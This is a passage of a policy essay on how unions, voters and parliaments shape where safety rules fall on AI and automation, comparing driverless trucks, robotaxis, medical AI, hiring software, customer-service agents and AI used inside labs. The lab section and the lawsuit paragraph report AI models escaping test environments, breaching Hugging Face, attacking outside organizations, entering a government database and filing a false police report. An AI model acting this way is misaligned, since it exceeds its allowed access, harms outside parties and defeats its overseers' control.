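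But they might not use the same power to slow AI down. Many own shares that gain value when their company moves faster, and a company that slowed down alone would fall behind its rivals. A union at a single trucking company has the same problem with nonunion competitors.

In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a petition against a Pentagon contract to analyze drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. Google let the contract expire. In 2024 it fired about 50 employees after sit-ins over a contract with the Israeli government, and kept the contract. By then technology companies had laid off many people, and jobs were easier to fill.

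In July 2026, more than 1,100 AI company employees signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. A government rule could bind every company, so none would have to slow down while its competitors continued. The signers were also asking for limits on technology that threatens their own bargaining power.

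Claude wrote over 90 percent of Anthropic's code contributions in September 2026, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (October 2026). Anthropic's engineers increasingly direct Claude and review its work. For now this may make each of them more valuable, because a resignation removes someone who oversaw a great deal of output. But it makes a walkout less effective. If any 100 of a company's 1,000 engineers could keep the software working, a strike would fail unless more than 900 people joined.

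The Hicks-Marshall rule supports the same conclusion. AI staff probably account for a small share of costs at companies that spend heavily on computing, and until recently nothing could replace them. This made them similar to the small crew in the earlier illustration, but they are also building the systems that could replace them. Staff who want binding limits have more reason to seek them now than after models can also choose experiments and check results.

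### What parliaments and voters would protect

Workers without a union contract or a licence can still vote. Politicians have said little about AI and work, though they are saying more each year. For *Meeting the Coming Wave*, Chueri and Törnberg collected 1.5 million speeches from 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026. They used a language model to identify 5,317 that dealt with AI and work, about one in 285, and checked its classifications against 728 speeches coded by people.

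Of the responses speakers proposed, 55 percent were to support or invest in AI, 22 percent to regulate or restrict it, 21 percent to train workers and 2 percent to compensate those who lose out. The radical left was the only party family that mostly wanted restrictions. Greens were evenly split, and social democrats, the traditional allies of unions, leaned toward supporting adoption. Radical-right parties sounded much like mainstream conservatives, although earlier research finds that workers at risk from automation are more likely to vote for the radical right.

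The calls for regulation favored workers in organized industries. The largest group, 36 percent, concerned copyright, the media and creative work, where unions, publishers and record companies lobby. Another 27 percent concerned protection against job loss. Only 13 percent concerned management by algorithm, platform work or human oversight, the issues closest to freelancers and call center staff. Speeches don't always lead to laws, though, and a government may act on issues its members seldom discuss.

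Public opinion is not much more protective of office work. *Performance or Principle* (Friis and Riley, 2025) surveyed 2,357 American adults about 940 occupations. Respondents supported automating 30 percent of the occupations with current AI, and 58 percent if AI clearly outperformed people at lower cost, according to Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace*. Nearly all accepted AI as an aid to human workers, according to *Where does the limit of our consent to automation lie?* from Poznań University of Economics and Business.

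Survey respondents objected to automating some jobs however good the software was. On a scale of moral repugnance from 1 to 7, clergy scored 5.91, childcare workers 5.86 and marriage and family therapists 5.64, according to Market Designer, the economist Alvin Roth's blog. The states that restrict AI therapy therefore probably have public support. Clerks and data entry workers lack that support, and respondents were willing to see cashiers replaced even before the technology was ready. Friis and Riley warn that this pattern could reinforce economic and racial inequality.

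Respondents were mostly judging other people's jobs in a hypothetical future, and they might feel differently after a wave of layoffs in their own town. But for now, these results give politicians little reason to defend copywriters.

### Job-loss reports and party politics

In November 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act. It would require large companies and federal agencies to tell the Labor Department how many people they have laid off because of AI and how many positions they have left unfilled.

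The unfilled positions are the more useful part to report, given the evidence that AI has reduced hiring more than it has caused layoffs. They are also harder to report honestly, since a manager may have several reasons for not replacing someone. New York State tried a simpler version in March 2025, when it added a question about automation to the form that employers must file before a large layoff. In the first months, no employer said yes. Reports like these would not stop a company from automating, but they could help workers find out that they share a problem.

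In *AI Policy & Labor Politics*, the policy writer Leicht expects jobs to crowd out most other questions about AI, because voters notice layoffs and parties already know how to campaign on them. In a later essay, *AI & Jobs*, Leicht argues that Democrats will be drawn to an anti-AI message about jobs. Their voters are more likely to be young, urban and in office work, and the party's populists already campaign against large corporations. Republicans find it harder to attack AI because they are in power as it spreads and count technology executives among their allies. Leicht expects them to emphasize the blue-collar jobs that data centers create.

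Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent allied with the Democrats, warned in an October 2025 report that AI and automation could eliminate nearly 100 million American jobs within a decade. In March 2026 he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a moratorium on new AI data centers.

But fights over particular jobs have not followed party lines. Donald Trump sided with the dockworkers in 2024, and Hawley is a Republican. The governor who vetoed the unions' bills on trucks, ports and therapy is a Democrat. So are the two governors who considered allowing robotaxis and then backed down. In Democratic-run states, unions have been arguing mainly with their own allies.

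Democrats won the midterm elections in November 2026. Reuters reported in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (November 2026) that investors were worried the victory would slow data center construction. The victory is consistent with Leicht's account but is weak evidence for it, because the president's party has lost House seats in all but two midterms since the Second World War. Democrats would still need Republican votes to enact a restriction over Trump's veto. They can more easily block bills that would override state limits on automation, such as the one that would let driverless trucks cross every state line.

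## Where safety rules fall and who asked for them

Unions usually give safety as a reason for limiting AI. The Teamsters argue that driverless trucks endanger other motorists, and therapists' associations argue that patients need a licensed person. The rules they want would also protect their members' jobs. A rule can be good even if its sponsors are self-interested, but sponsors may influence which systems governments examine closely. Safety scrutiny means the testing, reporting, licensing and outside review required before or during deployment. If it falls mostly on systems that threaten organized workers' jobs, some dangerous systems will get little of it because they don't threaten those jobs.

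### Bootleggers and Baptists

*Bootleggers and Baptists*, a 1983 article by the economist Bruce Yandle, offers a theory of why costly rules survive. When Yandle reviewed proposed federal regulations in the 1970s, he was surprised that some industry representatives feared he would succeed in getting rid of the rules. His example was the laws that closed bars on Sundays. Baptists supported them on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sold liquor illegally, supported them because they shut down the legal competition. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason for the law, and organized interests can supply the resources that politicians need to get elected.

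Yandle expected workers to behave like bootleggers too. He wrote that industry and labor both look to regulators for protection from rivals, new technology and losses that could threaten their profits or jobs. He also thought regulators prefer simple rules that apply to everyone, because such rules require fewer decisions and are easier to enforce. A rule requiring one person in every truck would suit both the union and the regulator.

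The theory also suggests looking at what a rule contains. Sunday closing laws didn't stop illegal liquor sales, which the Baptists presumably also opposed, so the laws served the bootleggers better than the Baptists. Similarly, requiring a human operator saves jobs whether or not the operator prevents crashes. Requiring companies to publish their crash rates would tell the public more about safety but save no jobs, and unions have campaigned much harder for the operator requirement.

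Safety is not always the moral argument that wins. *Bootleggers & Baptists* (2018), a later review of the theory by a government economist, found that the winning argument can vary greatly between administrations. When Donald Trump took the dockworkers' side in 2024, he talked about the harm automation does to workers.

### Six uses of AI

| Use | Checks before use | Who pressed for rules | Harm recorded |
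|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless trucks | A million test miles and a safety case in California, much less in Texas | Teamsters | No crashes that Aurora attributes to its system, over few miles |
| Robotaxis | State permits in California, few checks in many other states | City officials, first responders, drivers' unions | Fewer injury crashes than human drivers, but repeated trouble at construction and emergency scenes |
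| Medical AI | Federal clearance for many diagnostic tools, none for others | Doctors' and nurses' groups | Missed diagnoses |
| Hiring software | A yearly bias audit in New York City, notice to applicants in some states | Civil rights groups, some unions | Discrimination against applicants |
| Customer-service agents | Usually none | A call center workers' union | Wrong advice, lost money |
| AI used inside labs to build AI | A published safety plan in California, risk assessments in the EU | AI safety groups | Attacks on outside organizations |

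### Trucks with and without drivers

Crashes involving trucks killed 5,340 people in the United States in 2024, according to Phenomenal World, while the major airlines had no deaths. Yet anyone in the world can register a trucking company with the U.S. Department of Transportation and get approval within a few weeks. Some owners with bad safety records register again under another name. The consultant Rob Carpenter estimates that 10 to 20 percent of registered carriers are such "chameleon carriers", which would be at least 58,000 companies.

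The checks on working trucks are also uneven. CBS's *60 Minutes* reported that one chameleon carrier reset the electronic logs used to enforce the 11-hour driving limit so its drivers could work 18-hour shifts. In a May 2026 inspection drive, officials took 32 percent of more than 6,000 trucks off the road for violations. Inspectors can choose which trucks to stop, so the share among all trucks is probably lower. Human drivers must pass a test for a commercial licence, but a new company that uses them faces no requirement comparable to the million test miles California requires of a driverless-truck company.

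One recent crackdown on human truckers fits Yandle's theory well. In March 2026 federal regulators changed the rules for licences issued to foreign nationals, and about 97 percent of the 200,000 people who hold one will no longer qualify. The regulators cited safety, but admitted that they lacked the evidence to link these licences to a higher risk of accidents. Most of the industry welcomed the change, which reduces the supply of drivers and so the competition between carriers. Established carriers also want tougher checks on chameleon carriers, which endanger the public and undercut them on price. Few truckload drivers have a union, so employers are the organized interest here.

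Strict tests for driverless trucks could lead to more deaths if those trucks turn out to be safer than human drivers. The number of deaths depends on how many trucks a delay keeps off the road, so long tests would cause few extra deaths while fleets are small. Suppose human drivers have 1.5 fatal crashes per 100 million miles and driverless trucks would have half as many. The 200 trucks that Aurora planned to have by the end of 2026 would cover about 50 million miles a year, so delaying them by a year would mean about 0.4 extra fatal crashes. A year's delay in replacing all 294,000 drivers in Viscelli's estimate, who drive about 29 billion miles a year, would mean about 220.

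Texas, where most driverless trucks run, requires far less of them than California does. Texas began requiring state authorization for commercial driverless vehicles in 2026, and companies can get it largely on their own assurances. The same truck therefore faces much more scrutiny in California, although it is no more dangerous there.

### Robotaxis and the freeway ban

Waymo says its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver by June 2026. By its own analysis, they had 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, and 95 percent fewer crashes that caused serious injuries or worse (Sataua 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*).

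An outside study found nearly the same reduction in injuries. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group that insurers fund, compared about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 with human driving in the same places. Its *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 81 percent fewer injury crashes and 68 percent fewer crashes overall. The researchers counted only crashes that a person would typically report to the police. Waymo had 64 of these, and the 68 percent reduction implies that human drivers would have had about 200 over the same distance.

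Waymo's crash rate was 76 percent below the human rate in Phoenix and 35 percent below it in San Francisco, but 4 percent above it in Austin, where the sample was small. Both analyses depend on mileage that Waymo chose to publish. Federal rules have required companies to report crashes since 2021, but not miles. Other robotaxi companies do not volunteer their mileage, so nobody outside those companies can calculate their crash rates. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that Waymo's software changes constantly, so data from old miles may be a poor guide to the current system's safety.

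Some dangerous mistakes never appear in crash statistics. On November 5, 2026, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, California. Another tried to get around Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic. California's DMV barred the company's driverless cars from freeways starting November 11, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". The agency also complained of "recurring incursions" into construction zones (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*).

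Waymo said the incidents had caused no injuries or collisions, and paused its driverless freeway rides nationwide, which it had already had to restrict in May. Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026) reports that Waymo recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June because a fault could send them into closed freeway construction zones, a month after it recalled thousands for driving on flooded roads.

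The 82 percent figure can be accurate and the freeway ban still justified. Waymo only began offering freeway trips to passengers in California in November 2025, so most of its miles were probably on city streets. A car can also be much safer than a human driver on average and still be worse at driving near construction crews, who are at risk when it fails and didn't choose to ride in it.

Other failures are unlike anything a human driver would do. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* describes a teenager in Arizona who got out of a moving Waymo. The car braked, ran over the teenager's foot at four miles an hour, and stayed on it for more than eight minutes, though the foot was not broken.

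Police and fire departments have done more than drivers' unions to get federal attention. In July 2026 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration sent developers a letter warning of "a clear pattern" of driverless vehicles interfering with first responders. Some had driven into emergency scenes or blocked ambulances. The letter set no performance standard (Fischer, 2026, *Green Lights and Red Flags*). Representative Kevin Mullin, a California Democrat, then introduced a bill to require a hotline that answers within 30 seconds and to make vehicles leave an area within two minutes of an official notice. San Francisco's mayor, fire chief and police chief supported it. Firefighters and police officers are among the most heavily unionized workers in the country, but robotaxis do not threaten their jobs, so here they are closer to Yandle's Baptists, who support regulation on moral grounds.

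The same administration is also trying to speed up deployment. Later that month NHTSA allowed Zoox, another robotaxi company, to deploy up to 2,500 vehicles a year for two years, and began work on a national performance standard. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy had asked Congress for a voluntary pilot program that would preempt state laws. He had also asked for mandatory safety management systems and data sharing. Preemption would remove the state rules that unions have used. If the data sharing included mileage, it would fill the gap that IIHS identified.

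### Patients, job applicants and callers

US law classifies software that diagnoses or treats disease as a medical device, so its maker usually needs permission from the FDA before selling it. For most AI devices, the maker gets permission by showing that the device is similar to one already on the market, which often does not require a trial on patients. Congress exempted some tools in 2016, including certain software that makes a recommendation and lets a doctor check the reasoning.

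Gaps in safety rules can be dangerous. The FDA had not reviewed a tool that hundreds of hospitals used to warn staff about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A 2021 University of Michigan study found that the tool, made by the records company Epic, missed two-thirds of the patients who developed sepsis.

Health workers' groups have influenced who may use or supervise medical AI more than how it is tested. Radiologists' organizations asked the FDA to keep a physician confirming each result. Oregon's nurses' association supported a law that prohibits AI from using the title "nurse" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). The law may keep patients from mistaking software for a person, but it does not require testing of how well the software works.

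Hiring software gets less scrutiny, although it can affect far more people. Since July 2023, New York City has required employers that use certain automated screening tools to have them independently audited every year for racial and gender bias and to publish the results. When researchers checked 391 employers soon afterwards, only 18 had posted an audit. In 2023 a tutoring company paid $365,000 to settle a federal complaint that its software automatically rejected older applicants. Rejected applicants rarely know that software turned them down, and they have no union.

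Unions have focused on decisions about people who already have jobs. In October 2025 the California Federation of Labor Unions (2025) and allied groups urged Governor Newsom to sign Senate Bill 7, which would have required human oversight of major decisions about workers, such as firing. Newsom vetoed the bill that month.

Companies can deploy an AI customer-service agent without testing it, though a few states require them to disclose that it is not a person. The Communications Workers of America, which represents many call center workers, has backed a federal bill that would let callers ask to speak to a human in the United States. The recorded harms are mostly financial. Air Canada's chatbot gave a grieving customer the wrong information about fares, and in 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to compensate him. Although call center workers are unionized at some large companies,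 they have not secured serious safety rules for these agents, probably because few voters fear a wrong answer about a fare.

### AI used inside labs

AI companies use their own models, often before releasing them, to write code and run experiments that help build the next models. If these systems escape their developers' control, they could do far more damage than a robotaxi. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and breached Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Anthropic said the same year that Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organizations.

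California requires the largest developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks, report serious incidents, and send the state summaries of their assessments of risks from internal use. It does not require their models to pass a test. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks. The European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce those rules since August 2, 2026, with fines of up to 3 percent of a company's yearly sales.

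The Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents in October. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open in December or slip to January. On the record, the Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies. Its case is uncertain because the Act exempts research, and both incidents happened during testing. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers them. If it doesn't, the law is weakest during testing, when developers know least about what a model will do.

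Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco on November 12. The four nonprofits asked a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models, according to Swenson (2026), *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) lists agents that got into an Australian government healthcare database and submitted a false report to the Philadelphia police. It also alleges that OpenAI did not discover the July breach until days after it happened. The plaintiffs cite Anthropic's warning to investors that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic incident.

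No union is a plaintiff, and no labor group is known to have asked for the Commission's inquiries. Lab employees asked for government action in their July 2026 open letter, but they have no union. An AI system that helps build other AI systems directly threatens only the jobs of researchers and engineers. The workers who may eventually lose jobs to the results are spread across the economy, and few would see a lab's internal testing as their concern.

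### What determines scrutiny

Pressure from unions explains only part of where safety rules fall. Unions helped keep robotaxis out of Massachusetts, and in California they may have helped delay driverless trucks. But the FDA reviews medical AI whether or not the affected workers have a union, and unions have not won testing of AI customer-service agents. Unions seem to have more effect on whether the law requires a person to be present than on whether anyone tests the machine.

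Physical danger better explains where safety rules fall. Vehicles and medical devices face tests that hiring software and chatbots do not, and California requires ten times as many test miles for heavy vehicles as for light ones. But danger alone can't explain why a company with human drivers can start hauling freight within weeks. Regulators also examine new deadly risks more strictly than familiar ones.

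Visible deaths and injuries affect when safety rules are adopted. The FDA got its main powers over medical devices in 1976, after the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive, had injured many women. In October 2023, a driverless car from Waymo's rival Cruise dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street, and California suspended the company's permits about three weeks later. Chatbots have also been linked to deaths, and states have since regulated AI therapy. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports thirty complaints against OpenAI from people present at a school shooting in British Columbia. Truck crashes kill far more people, but only a few at a time, and they rarely make national news.

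The best predictor of whether AI is tested before use is whether an agency has the right powers. The FDA already had authority over medical devices, and California's DMV over vehicles, when AI versions arrived. The United States has no equivalent agency for AI models. Federal officials can still intervene, as they did when they suspended Anthropic's Mythos 5, according to Faegre Drinker's *Frontier AI Models, Cybersecurity, and Reactions from the Trump Administration* (2026). But such interventions don't require every developer to pass a test.

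Incumbent firms also influence safety rules, supporting some and opposing others. Large trucking companies support tougher checks on their smallest rivals, and Waymo would probably gain from a rule that made its competitors publish mileage. AI companies have publicly warned about the dangers of their products, and some of their chief executives favor slowing down. But in *Big Tech Sends Hypocritical AI 'Warning' Letter*, Public Citizen accuses the companies of fighting to weaken or block safeguards while issuing such warnings. If the biggest developers wanted rules mainly to shut out newcomers, they would probably lobby for a demanding law, but much of the industry has lobbied against state laws.

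Six cases are too few to separate these explanations properly, because the systems that can kill someone are also the ones with an established regulator. But the cases do not support the claim that safety rules simply appear where workers are organized. The case of AI used inside labs supports the weaker claim that a very risky system can get little scrutiny when it threatens no organized group.

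### An alliance between unions and AI safety advocates

AI safety advocates want governments to reduce the risk that powerful AI escapes human control or helps people cause mass harm. Their organizations are small, while the AFL-CIO's 64 unions have nearly 15 million members, so an alliance with labor is appealing. The two groups have already worked on the same side several times.

In 2024 advocates sought support from the actors' union SAG-AFTRA for Senate Bill 1047, a California bill that would have required developers to guard against catastrophic harm from their largest models. The union backed the bill, but Governor Newsom vetoed it. Leicht cites the campaign as a precedent for an alliance with workers whose jobs AI threatens.

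Unions did better at defending state laws. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. AFL-CIO's *Unions Urge Senators to Remove Ban on State-Level AI Accountability Laws* records opposition from the federation and 29 national unions. AI safety groups also opposed the ban, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Unions and safety groups could not have won that margin alone, and Republican governors and child-protection groups had also objected. That November the AFL-CIO (2025) wrote to House members to oppose a second attempt, which also failed. In December President Trump issued an executive order aimed at limiting state AI laws.

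The clearest joint effort by unions and AI safety groups came in May 2026. Economic Policy Institute's *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers* (2026) has signatures from the AFL-CIO, the Service Employees, the Communications Workers and the Writers Guild of America West, and from the safety groups Encode AI, Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Future of Life Institute. The signers asked Congress to protect workers' rights and to make any federal law a minimum that states could exceed, but did not ask for tests of the most powerful models. Public Citizen also signed, but when it sued the AI companies six months later, none of the unions on the letter joined the suit. So far the safety groups have mostly supported labor's agenda and received little support for their own.

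Advocates have good reasons to keep working with unions. Unions can mobilize members in every state, and Leicht warns that if advocates stay out of labor politics, no politician may be willing to take the political risk of passing their proposals. Workers can also supply evidence, because nurses and drivers see AI fail before regulators do, and a union can protect an employee who reports the failure.

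Allying with threatened workers carries political risks for advocates. Leicht argues that it will make it harder for them to persuade officials who want faster AI development, and that a later backlash against one partner could hurt both. That argument has weakened since he made it in early 2025, because Democrats, who stress the need for AI regulation, have since won control of Congress.

The partners also want different things. Many safety advocates hope that AI will bring enormous benefits, and would welcome a robotaxi that prevents injuries. If Waymo's record holds up, advocates who backed a ban on driverless cars would be supporting a rule that causes more crashes, and they would lose credibility when they asked for evidence-based limits on AI labs. Unions can also leave the alliance once employers pay them enough. The West Coast longshoremen accepted machines in 1960 in return for a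 fund, and a union that made a similar deal over AI would have less reason to care how carefully anyone tested the system.

The alliance makes most sense where both sides need the same rule. Both want states to remain free to regulate, and both would benefit from mandatory incident reports, published mileage for every robotaxi company, and legal protection for employees who reveal dangers inside a lab. Human-operator rules are a worse basis for cooperation, because the union gets what it wants even if the operator makes nobody safer. Advocates would do better to back only joint bills whose safety provisions would be worth passing without the job protections.
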